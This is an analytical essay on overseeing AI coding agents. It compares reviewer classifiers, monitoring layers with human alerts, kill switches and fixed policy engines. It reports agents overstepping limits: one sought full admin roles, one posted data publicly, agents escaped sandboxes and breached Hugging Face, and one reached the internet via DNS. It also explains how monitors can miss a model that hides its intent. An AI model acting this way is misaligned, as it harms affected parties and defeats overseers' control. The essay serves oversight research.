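Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers and advised them to use it in isolated environments. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans, but Enterprise customers and developers using the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in. According to the November 2026 documentation, auto mode has been the default on every plan and provider since version 2.1.283 when Claude Code runs in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in manual mode, as do scripted runs unless the developer chooses otherwise. In October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers.

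### Why context matters

The strongest reason to use a model to approve or block actions is that the same command can be harmless in one session and disastrous in another. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. An administrator might have a good reason to assign that role on another day, but the classifier blocked it because it didn't match the request. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked that too. Anthropic selected these successes, so they don't show how often the classifier gets such cases right, but they illustrate the kind of judgement it has to make.

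A reviewer can use only the context it receives, and the two products provide different context. Codex's reviewer gets the results of relevant tool calls. Claude Code removes tool results from its requests to the classifier so that hostile text in a file or web page can't reach the classifier directly. Anthropic has added some facts back by other means. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

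In the customer-records example, the agent would find the forty legal holds by querying the hold register, which would return them as a tool result. Codex's reviewer might therefore have this information before it ruled on the deletion. Claude Code's classifier would not, unless the user had mentioned the holds or the company had set up the software to pass them on. The classifier might still block the deletion as too destructive for a vague request to "clear out" old records. But if the user had written "delete these 1,000 records", it could approve the deletion with nothing in its input to show that forty of them were under a hold.

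### Users who switch the protection off

Holders of this view also argue that asking people for approval more often doesn't make them safer, because they find ways to stop the questions. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. Some write rules that are far too broad. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python", and one person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. Others approve commands they don't understand, because they are tired or lack the expertise.

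Anthropic found a similar pattern among its customers. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for languages such as Python that have much the same effect. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those who have written a rule, which changes them by a factor of two. The share with such rules is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

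In the same data, 62% of users had either turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Those choices carry very different risks, since someone might click "don't ask again" for a command that only lists files. A more informative figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that start in the bypass mode, where almost nothing prompts the user.

Users have lost files by running an agent without protection. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. This happened most often when the user had turned on full access and was running Codex with neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The model tried to create a temporary home folder by redefining the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then deleted the real one by mistake.

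Even users who keep the prompts on approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic reads the difference as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but Anthropic grants that most prompts concern harmless commands, and people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of internal traffic. When nearly all requests are harmless, careful and careless reviewers both approve almost everything, so only a test with dangerous actions can tell them apart. Both companies report that their reviewers stop most of the dangerous actions in such tests.

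The settings data are a good argument against constant prompts, but a reviewer model isn't the only alternative. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to fix the sandbox first, by adding the folders they use and allowing precise commands such as the one that runs their tests. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a different approach, a prototype that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built before auto mode existed. It let a small model approve the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. Zhou dropped it when auto mode arrived.

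The customers in Vorwerck's article for Anthropic are satisfied, but each still keeps some decisions from the classifier. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright in their settings, including recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns auto mode off when he works on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens", he told Vorwerck. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

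### When the model is the final boundary

Both companies describe their reviewers as one layer among several. Anthropic calls its classifier "a second gate", and OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, agent identities and other controls for agents that run continuously. The systems as a whole do have several layers, but a single action may face only one check that could stop it. The table gives the final boundary for some typical actions.

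| Action | Last check whose approval it needs |
|---|---|
| Codex edits a file in its own workspace | The sandbox |
| Claude Code runs a test command that a narrow rule allows | The fixed rule |
| Claude Code runs a command that matches an ask rule | The user |
| Either reviewer approves an upload to an outside website that would accept it | The reviewer model |
| Claude Code's classifier approves a push to a protected branch | The server that hosts the code |

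The reviewer is therefore the last check on most of the actions it approves outside the sandbox or the working folder. In OpenAI's snapshot, such actions were rare because the sandbox had already handled routine work, but they include ones that can reach other people's systems. A push to a protected branch still faces another check, because the server can apply its own rules and refuse the push even after the classifier has approved it.

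A hard deny doesn't change this. Anthropic's hard denies are sentences that the classifier reads, and it can apply one only if it recognises that an action falls under it. Suppose a company forbids sending customer data outside the organisation, and the agent tries to upload a file to an unfamiliar address. If the classifier misidentifies the address as a trusted internal service, it won't apply the rule. The rule is "unconditional" only in the sense that neither the user nor an exception can override it once the classifier has matched it.

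Anthropic directs companies to use a deny rule, in the permission settings that administrators manage, for actions that must never run. Ordinary code applies that rule before the classifier sees the action, and no user can override it. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. If he did this with an instruction to the classifier, the model still has to recognise what counts as a message, whereas if he denied the e-mail and Slack tools in the permission settings, code blocks them every time.

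Instructions in conversation give even weaker protection. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block a push, but it has to find the instruction in the transcript again at every check. Claude Code shortens long conversations to make room, and Anthropic warns that this can remove the instruction, which also removes the protection.

A gap in a permission rule can also leave a decision to the model without anyone noticing. A team might want a person to approve every push, so it adds an ask rule for commands that begin with `git push`. If Claude instead writes `git -C folder push`, which pushes from a named folder, the rule doesn't match. The command then goes to the classifier, which allows ordinary pushes by default, so the model decides on a push that the team expected a person to approve. Anthropic documents this gap and suggests a script that inspects the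 whole command.

In Codex, the reviewing model can block an action even after a user has approved it. A user can approve a single retry of an action that Auto-review denied, but the retry goes back to the reviewer with a note of the user's approval. According to OpenAI, the reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Requiring both approvals makes the check stricter, but a user who disagrees can still change the settings, and may well end up in Full Access mode.

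Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review won't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions don't go to the reviewer. The researchers recommend separate monitoring for those risks, including monitoring of the agent's reasoning.

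## The view that models should raise alerts and people should decide

On this view, a language model should only monitor an agent, and a person should decide what to do about the monitor's alerts. The person who receives an alert can stop the agent, order repairs, change the rules or dismiss the alert as a false alarm.

### Why a person should decide

People who hold this view think someone must be accountable for consequential decisions. Suppose the records agent deletes records that a court later asks to see. A manager who approved the deletion can explain it under oath and lose their job if it was reckless. A reviewer model can generate an explanation, but nobody can hold it accountable. For this reason, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues send production deployments to a person even when the evidence is complete.

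But accountability doesn't require a person to approve every action. A manager who lets an agent pay refunds of up to $100 is responsible for those refunds without seeing any of them, because he or she chose the limit and can lower it. Someone who has to approve 1,000 deletions in an afternoon will be blamed for a bad one but has little chance of spotting it. A person with real authority should therefore be responsible for each kind of action, but how many individual actions that person should see remains an open question. OpenAI places some responsibility above the level of individual actions. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company judges at each stage of a model's development whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group may review those judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

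A person can also question the rule itself. Suppose the company's lawyers hear that a regulator is about to open an investigation, but nobody has issued a legal hold yet. The rule still permits the deletion of records with no activity for seven years, so a policy engine would allow it. A model might notice the problem if it had access to the lawyers' e-mails, but it has no authority to suspend company policy. The head of the legal department can stop the deletion, rewrite the rule and take responsibility for both.

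Models are still necessary under this view, because people can't read everything that agents do. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, suggests that many language models could read security logs continuously, since the logs are "too much for any one human to handle".

A monitor's false alarms are also less disruptive than a reviewer model's, because they only take someone time to read, whereas a reviewer that wrongly blocks an action interrupts the agent's work. A company can therefore set a monitor to flag weaker signs of trouble, though its alerts may arrive after the damage is done.

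### What the law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits and detect malfunctions. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

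Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This is a modest requirement, since a person can know about the bias and still approve everything when tired. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

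Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. The closest requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Alerts could meet that requirement. A reviewer model that approves actions on its own arguably could too, if a person can override it and stop the system. Most coding agents probably aren't high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to them.

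Most of these duties would have applied from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary but deals with agents directly. It advises companies to define checkpoints where a person must approve an action, especially if the action is high-stakes or irreversible, and to make sure this oversight stays effective. This implies that agents can take routine, reversible actions without approval. Under this advice, a person would have to approve deleting the customer records, because the company can't reliably undo the deletion.

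### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI monitors the agents that its staff train, test and work with. In March 2026, it disclosed a fairly simple monitor. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking read the sessions of internal coding agents after they ended, including the agents' reasoning and tool use. It checked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

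In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and datasets. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters timeline that dates the first escape attempts to as early as 9 July and the breach to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff found clues in their logs only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. People familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that its evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company acknowledges that it hadn't switched on the monitors for those evaluations.

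#### The expanded system

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described an expanded system with four automated layers and a human response. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. The early layers use little computing power, and the later ones examine fewer cases in more depth.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal computations. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. The probes may still miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to Layer 1. OpenAI's internal Codex traffic skips the probes and goes straight to Layer 1, as do its frontier runs of reinforcement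 learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

Layer 1 is a language model. OpenAI calls it a reviewer, but it is a monitor because the agent doesn't need its approval. It reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For traffic that skips the probes, it checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checking this traffic at least every 30 minutes.

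When Layer 1 flags something, an investigative agent in Layer 2 reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses a security investigator to look for incidents where someone may need to intervene, and an alignment investigator to look for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person.

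When paging is on, top-priority alerts usually reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts automatically pause the work while people investigate. A version of the system monitors some outside customers' use of OpenAI's most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation and alert the customer's security team, so the person who decides may work for the customer.

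The monitors run alongside training without delaying it, and when they flag a training sample, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged. If OpenAI lowered the reward whenever a model's reasoning revealed misconduct, the model might learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it.

All this reading takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the amount at roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The estimate dates from August, when OpenAI was still expanding the system.

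### The replay and the September escape

To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI says it believes the warning would have given responders time to interrupt the agents.

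A replay like this tests a system against an incident its builders already know about. It is a useful minimum, since a monitor that missed the recorded attack would be hard to defend. But OpenAI expanded the system because of this incident, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result. The replay also didn't test the human half of the system, because nobody had to interpret the alert at the time and decide whether to halt the evaluation.

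The usefulness of the 30-hour lead also depends on when the alert arrives. OpenAI pages people outside working hours only for frontier training, and the Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation. If working hours mean Monday to Friday, an alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, unless it was one that automatically pauses the work.

OpenAI had a better test in September, from a live case. During a training run, a model found that it could reach the internet through DNS queries, the lookups computers use to find a website's address, although its environment was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

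The shutdown took much longer. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had written that teams paged for a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they could conclusively rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The September response took about five times as long, even though the alert was correct and a person had seen it almost immediately. A person deciding whether to stop a run also needs clear instructions for doubtful cases and a working stop mechanism.

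#### A stop switch that a model can use

OpenAI has since built such a mechanism. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before it generates output for that job. Once someone stops a job, Control Room denies its further requests, so the shutdown doesn't depend on the job's own code. If Control Room fails, all requests fail.

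The "decision to intervene" doesn't have to come from a person. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a monitoring system can itself send Control Room a request to terminate a job. This departs from the strict form of the view, but it is easy to defend. If a model wrongly stops a research run, OpenAI loses some time and computing power, whereas a model that wrongly approves an action can let an attack through. Some stops could do more damage, however. An agent halted halfway through moving a customer database could leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published how many false alerts have led to interventions, so outsiders can't yet judge how much disruption the automatic stops cause.

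### How many alerts a team can read

The view depends on people having time to consider the alerts they receive. If a team has $n$ people who each spend $h$ hours a day on alerts, and an alert takes $m$ minutes, the team's daily capacity is:

$$C = \frac{60\,n\,h}{m}$$

If each alert takes one person 30 minutes, the time OpenAI allows for ruling out a top-priority alert, ten people who each spend six hours a day on alerts can review $60 \times 10 \times 6 / 30 = 120$ alerts a day.

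Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, of which 20 contain something dangerous. A monitor scores each session and raises an alert for every score above a chosen threshold. The table compares two thresholds, assuming the team picks alerts at random when it can't read them all. The error rates are invented because OpenAI hasn't published detection rates for its monitors.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
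|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sessions flagged | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 2,000 (2%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| Alerts a day | 2,019 | 114 |
| Alerts the team reads | 120 | 114 |
| Dangerous sessions that a person sees | About 1 | 14 |

The monitor catches 95% of dangerous sessions at the low threshold and 70% at the high one, yet people read far fewer dangerous sessions at the low threshold. The team could improve this by reading the alerts in order of score. It would then see about 14 dangerous sessions under either setting, because reading only the top 120 alerts amounts to using the high threshold. The other dangerous sessions would still go unread.

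More generally, let $N_h$ and $N_d$ be the numbers of harmless and dangerous sessions, $f$ the share of harmless ones that the monitor flags, and $r$ its catch rate. The team can keep up only if:

$$f N_h + r N_d \leq C$$

With a catch rate of 70%, $f$ can be at most 0.106%, or about one harmless session in a thousand. If the company doubles its use of agents and keeps the same team, the limit falls to about 0.05%. Unless the monitor improves, the company then has to raise the threshold, and people see a smaller share of the dangerous sessions even though nobody decided that they should.

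The team could also read faster. At five minutes an alert, it could review 720 a day, which would allow a lower threshold. But people might not recognise the dangerous ones at that speed.

Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all its workloads. OpenAI does not page anyone about internal Codex traffic, even though the monitors cover all of it.

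#### Sessions that nobody reads

OpenAI's investigative agents can reduce the number of alerts people have to read by dismissing false alarms. In the example, an investigator could go through all 2,019 alerts from the low threshold and pass on the 120 most serious. If it ranked them well, people might see 18 of the dangerous sessions instead of 14. But if it wrongly dismisses an alert, it has made the final decision on that session, because no person will look at it. People may also start from its account of the alerts it passes on, and a poor summary could mislead them.

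People decide what to do about the alerts, but the monitor also decides, in effect, that everything below the threshold needs no attention. A company could ask people to check a random sample of the unflagged sessions, but dangerous sessions are too rare for this to work. With the high threshold, 99,886 sessions go unflagged each day, and six of them are dangerous. If the team read 12 unflagged sessions a day, it would come across a dangerous one about once every four years.

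A model can sample far more. At the 5% rate that OpenAI uses for activity its probes don't flag, a second model would read about 5,000 of the unflagged sessions a day. These would include a dangerous session roughly every three days, though the model would still have to recognise it. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews some of its internal traffic only by sampling a much smaller share, 0.2%, and that this traffic included the incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the example, a 0.2% sample would include a dangerous session about once every 12 weeks.

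## Can fixed rules express what has to be decided?

People who want fixed rules to decide and people who would let a model decide disagree mainly about how much of a decision a company can write down in advance. Both accept that rules are predictable. But a rule can use only the fields the software passes to it. If a rule about outgoing e-mail receives only the sender, the recipient and the size of the attachment, it can't distinguish a sales brochure from a customer list of the same size. Defenders of rules would add a field for the attachment's contents. Their critics doubt that anyone can think of all the necessary fields before something goes wrong.

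### Rules about a sequence of actions

An agent can commit a violation through steps that are each allowed. For example, it can leak customer data by reading the database and then e-mailing someone outside the company. A rule that checks only the current action can prevent this leak only by blocking all outside e-mail, including ordinary correspondence.

Kaptein and colleagues would give the rule the agent's history as well. In their framework, each policy $j$ is a function:

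$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \longrightarrow [0, 1]$$

$A$ is the agent's identity and registered details, and $P_i$ is its path, meaning the steps it has completed, with their inputs and outputs. $s^*$ is the action the agent proposes next, and $\Sigma$ is a record that covers all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs always give the same result, so this is still a fixed rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1.

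To catch the leak, the software gives each data source a sensitivity level and stores the highest level the agent has read. When the agent tries to send something outside, the policy divides that level by the highest possible level. An agent that has read records at level 3 out of 4 gets a score of 0.75. The company decides which scores let the action pass, pause it for a person to review, or block it.

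The shared record $\Sigma$ matters when a violation involves two agents. Suppose a bank has to keep advisers who know about pending deals apart from its traders. An advisory agent reads the deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a record that covers both can reveal the breach.

Most policies can be checked without looking back over the whole path, even when it runs to thousands of steps. Kaptein and colleagues store a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval and the number of steps, and update them after every step. This considerably weakens the case against rules. Once the software stores the highest sensitivity level, a rule about a sequence becomes a rule about one more field, and even an engine that judges each request separately could apply it.

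The resulting rule is still crude, because its score depends on what the agent has read and not on what the e-mail contains. An agent that has read customer records gets the same score, 0.75, whether its e-mail leaks them or confirms a meeting. The history can also be incomplete. If the agent writes a script that reads the database and sends the e-mail, then runs it as a single step, the policy may not receive the two actions separately. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem.

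Combining many policies creates another difficulty. The framework calculates the probability that an action violates at least one of them:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, which could block an action that no single policy would block. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so if all ten react to the same sensitive file, the file counts ten times. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a flag-only mode before enforcing it. They report no experiments, and two of the three work at Kyvvu, the company that makes their reference implementation.

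### Agents that drift within their permissions

A path covers one task, but some harm builds up over many tasks. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue that an agent can keep to its permissions and still become unsafe, because of a model update, a changed prompt or attackers who have learned where the limits are. One transfer of $4,800 may be ordinary, but five in a row to the same destination may be structuring, which means splitting a payment to stay under a reporting threshold. They point out that the Cedar rules in Amazon's AgentCore evaluate each request without reference to earlier ones.

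They propose to allow an action $x$ only if:

$$S(x) \geq U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + \varepsilon$$

$S$ estimates how capable the agent is of acting correctly, given the evidence so far. $U$ estimates the risk from recent changes in its behaviour, $SB$ the risk that it treats some groups of people unfairly, and $RG$ the risk that an action that is harmless alone is harmful as part of a sequence. The margin $\varepsilon$ adds caution. Marín and Chaudhary call this a design principle, and they only conjecture that the three risks cover the failures on record.

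Their remedy is to use statistical tests for drift and unfairness, and to match sequences of actions against known patterns. They object to using a language model as the evaluator because it adds delay and cost, and somebody would then have to govern it. In their worked example of structuring, the overall safety index stays healthy throughout the attack, but the pattern matcher blocks the last transfer. A pattern matcher is a fixed rule that takes earlier actions into account, so the example is an argument for better rules.

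Drift is harder to put into a rule. Suppose a refund agent approves 10% of claims in spring and 40% in autumn, and every refund is below its limit. A statistical test would detect the change, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had become lax or the company had shipped a faulty product. A reviewer model that judged one refund at a time would miss the change altogether. A good response to this kind of problem is to alert a person who can find out why the approval rate rose.

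It is unclear how common such drift is. Marín and Chaudhary report no empirical test of their system. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42%, with the decline typically starting after 73 interactions. This is evidence that agents can get worse at their work over time, but not that they become dangerous.

### VeriWeave on 60,000 synthetic cases

VeriWeave's formula allows an action only if the required evidence is in place and no rule denies the action or calls for review. VeriWeave has gone through two evaluations. In the larger one, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues generated 30 batches of 2,000 cases in five areas, including healthcare, financial services and software engineering. Some cases had missing evidence, conflicting rules or actions that no rule covered. Others contained attacks, such as forged signatures, a flood of weak documents, or policy-like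 text in a document with no authority.

VeriWeave gave the right answer in 98.88% of cases and never wrongly allowed an action. Its roughly 670 errors were of other kinds, such as sending a permissible action to a person. A system based on users' roles got 58.6% right, and one based on attributes such as department got 49.5%, but neither could represent evidence requirements or human review, so they had little chance of doing well.

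The researchers acknowledge that the answer key encodes the same evidence and review requirements that VeriWeave enforces. The 98.88% therefore measures how faithfully the software carries out its policy, including under attack. This is a useful test because software often fails to do what its designers intended, but software that enforced a bad policy could get the same score.

The researchers also removed one control at a time. The last column of the table gives the share of attacks that got an action allowed that should have been reviewed or denied.

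| Control removed | False-allow rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence requirements | 28.7% | 57.2% |
| Precedence of deny rules | 21.2% | 0% |
| Review of actions that no rule covers | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| Human review of high-impact actions | 8.9% | 0% |
| Use of the policy version that applied at the time | 6.7% | 0% |
| Check for contradictions between documents | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Each control prevents some errors that the others miss, so there is reason to use all of them. Their order of importance may be different in a real company, because it depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers generated. For example, the contradiction check hardly matters here, but it could matter a lot to a company whose lawyers issue and withdraw legal holds by e-mail.

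### VeriWeave and a language model on 150 legal cases

The smaller evaluation had an answer key that didn't come from VeriWeave's policy. The researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, split equally among public administration, company IT, and data and AI governance. Two people with experience in at least one relevant field judged every case without seeing each other's answers or any system's. They would have allowed 80 of the actions, sent 20 for review and denied 50.

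The comparison included VeriWeave, the policy engines OPA and Cedar, and Google's language model Gemma 4 31B. The table gives a separate count for each kind of error.

| | Agreed with the two people | False allows (out of 70) | Needless reviews (out of 80) | Denials softened to reviews (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 146 of 150 (97.3%) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar (each) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 0 | 30 | 0 |

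The three rule-based systems sent 37.5% of the permissible actions to a person, while Gemma sent one of them. For a company with thousands of requests a day, that difference could determine whether the arrangement is workable.

#### Why the rules were too cautious

The result is weaker evidence against rules than it looks. The researchers drafted their own answers before the two people judged the cases, and the drafts marked 30 more cases for review than the two people did. Those 30 cases account for all the errors of the rule-based systems. VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar got identical scores because they ran equivalent policies, which were as cautious as the researchers who wrote them. A revised policy might have done much better on the same engines. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues similarly warn against reading the scores as limits of OPA or Cedar.

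The inputs also differed. OPA and Cedar received structured fields, while Gemma received the facts of each scenario and summaries of the official sources, much like the material the two people read. This gave Gemma a better chance of agreeing with the two people, but it also fairly reflects what each method can use in practice.

One point in the model's favour is that Gemma managed without anyone writing a rule for each kind of case. The researchers had studied the law and written the scenarios themselves, but they still wrote rules that the two people judged too cautious in 30 cases. However, nobody has reported how hard it would be to write a rule that releases those 30 while still catching the 20 that did need a review.

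#### How much "no false allows" can establish

A false allow was possible in only 70 of the 150 cases, since the right answer to the other 80 was to allow the action. If a system lets through a share $p$ of such cases, the chance that it gets 70 in a row right is $(1-p)^{70}$. This chance falls to 5% when:

$$(1-p)^{70} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 4.2\%$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company whose agents propose 1,000 forbidden actions a month would let through about 42. Even this bound assumes that the 70 cases resemble the ones the company will face. The same arithmetic applies to the rule-based systems, but an engineer can also read their rules to check that a prohibition covers a particular case, and cannot inspect Gemma in a comparable way.

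The reported figures for needless reviews also need correcting. Gemma's false-review rate is 1/150, or 0.67%, by the researchers' formula, but they report 2.67%, which counts all four of its errors. They report 76% for the role-based system, which is impossible under the formula because only 80 of the 150 cases (53%) could have produced a needless review. The column appears to include every error except false allows. The 20% for VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar is correct either way, so the mistake makes Gemma look slightly worse than it was.

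In its other three errors, Gemma sent forbidden actions to a person when it should have refused them. That does no harm if the person refuses them, but a tired approver may let them through.

The two people also agreed on all 150 cases, which is unusual for legal questions, and their average confidence was 4.87 out of 5. This is most likely because the scenarios were clear-cut. If so, the test contained few of the borderline decisions that people want a model's judgement for, and Gemma's 97.3% may not hold on those.

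### Judgement calls that only lack a field

Defenders of rules can argue that many decisions seem to need judgement only because the rule lacks a fact. The software can supply that fact by looking up an old customer record in the hold register before deciding whether to delete it, or by adding up the five transfers of $4,800.

There is a mathematical version of this argument. Bray, Green and colleagues (2026), in *From Question to Evidence*, prove that a small set of database operations can answer any question that someone can state in first-order logic (conditions built from "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all") about a finite database. For the customer records, the condition on a record $r$ is:

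$$\varphi(r) = \text{Inactive}(r) \wedge \neg \exists h \, \text{Hold}(h, r)$$

In words, the record is inactive and no hold $h$ applies to it. The proof converts each part of the formula into an operation. "There exists a hold" becomes a list of the forty record numbers in the hold register. "Not" removes those records from the list of all records. "And" keeps only the ones that are also inactive, which leaves the 960 that the agent may delete. A second theorem adds counting, totals, rankings and time windows, so a program could also add up the week's transfers to one account.

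Fixed rules can therefore express anything a company can define exactly over data it has recorded. The difficulty is in defining and recording things. Legal holds and test results are already in some system, so a rule only needs a connection to it. But to record whether an e-mail reveals anything about a customer, someone has to read the e-mail first. If a model reads it, the model has made the judgement, even if a rule uses the answer.

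Somebody also has to realise that the field is missing. After an accident, people can nearly always name a fact that would have prevented it, so the argument is more useful for explaining past failures than for preventing new ones. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues offer a partial answer in VeriWeave, which sends actions that no rule covers to a person, so repeated reviews of the same kind show where the policy needs extending. But this works only if no rule matches. In the earlier case of the expected investigation, the rule for inactive records matches, so nobody learns that a field was missing.

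### Models that draft the rules

Several designs try to combine a model's understanding of language with the predictability of code. In one, a model writes the rule and a person approves it. AWS generates Cedar policies from plain-language instructions, and these policies can depend on the user's role and on details of the tool call, such as an amount or a region.

The model can make a mistake only when it drafts the rule, so a person can look for the mistake before the rule takes effect. But it may be hard to see. Suppose the company asks for a rule that permits the deletion of records "more than seven years old", and the model drafts a condition on the date the customer opened the account. The rule looks sensible, but it would let the agent delete the records of the company's longest-standing customers.

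The approver is more likely to notice this error in the rule's effects than in its wording. If old cases are replayed under the new policy and it allows an agent to delete customers who bought something last week, the error is obvious. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also suggest running the policy in "shadow mode", where it produces decisions without enforcing them. Neither test will expose errors in how the policy handles situations that haven't come up yet.

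Kaptein and colleagues suggest giving the person who writes a policy less freedom. They argue that most company policies follow a few patterns, such as requiring approval before a certain type of action or setting a maximum sensitivity level. A compliance officer could choose a template and fill in the values without programming. A model could do the same, and an approver would then check a few values instead of a page of code.

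### Models that interpret the request

Developers can also write and test programs in advance and use the model only to work out what the user is asking for. Bray and colleagues at the software company MasterControl built such a system for questions about manufacturing data. One of their examples is "How many approved temperature-excursion deviations occurred last week?" A query could return the wrong number if it uses the wrong meaning of "last week" (the calendar week or the last seven days) or counts sensor readings instead of incidents.

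In their system, the model converts the question into an agreed form, and a fixed policy selects the approved program. The model doesn't write database queries. If no program covers the question, the system asks for clarification or rejects it.

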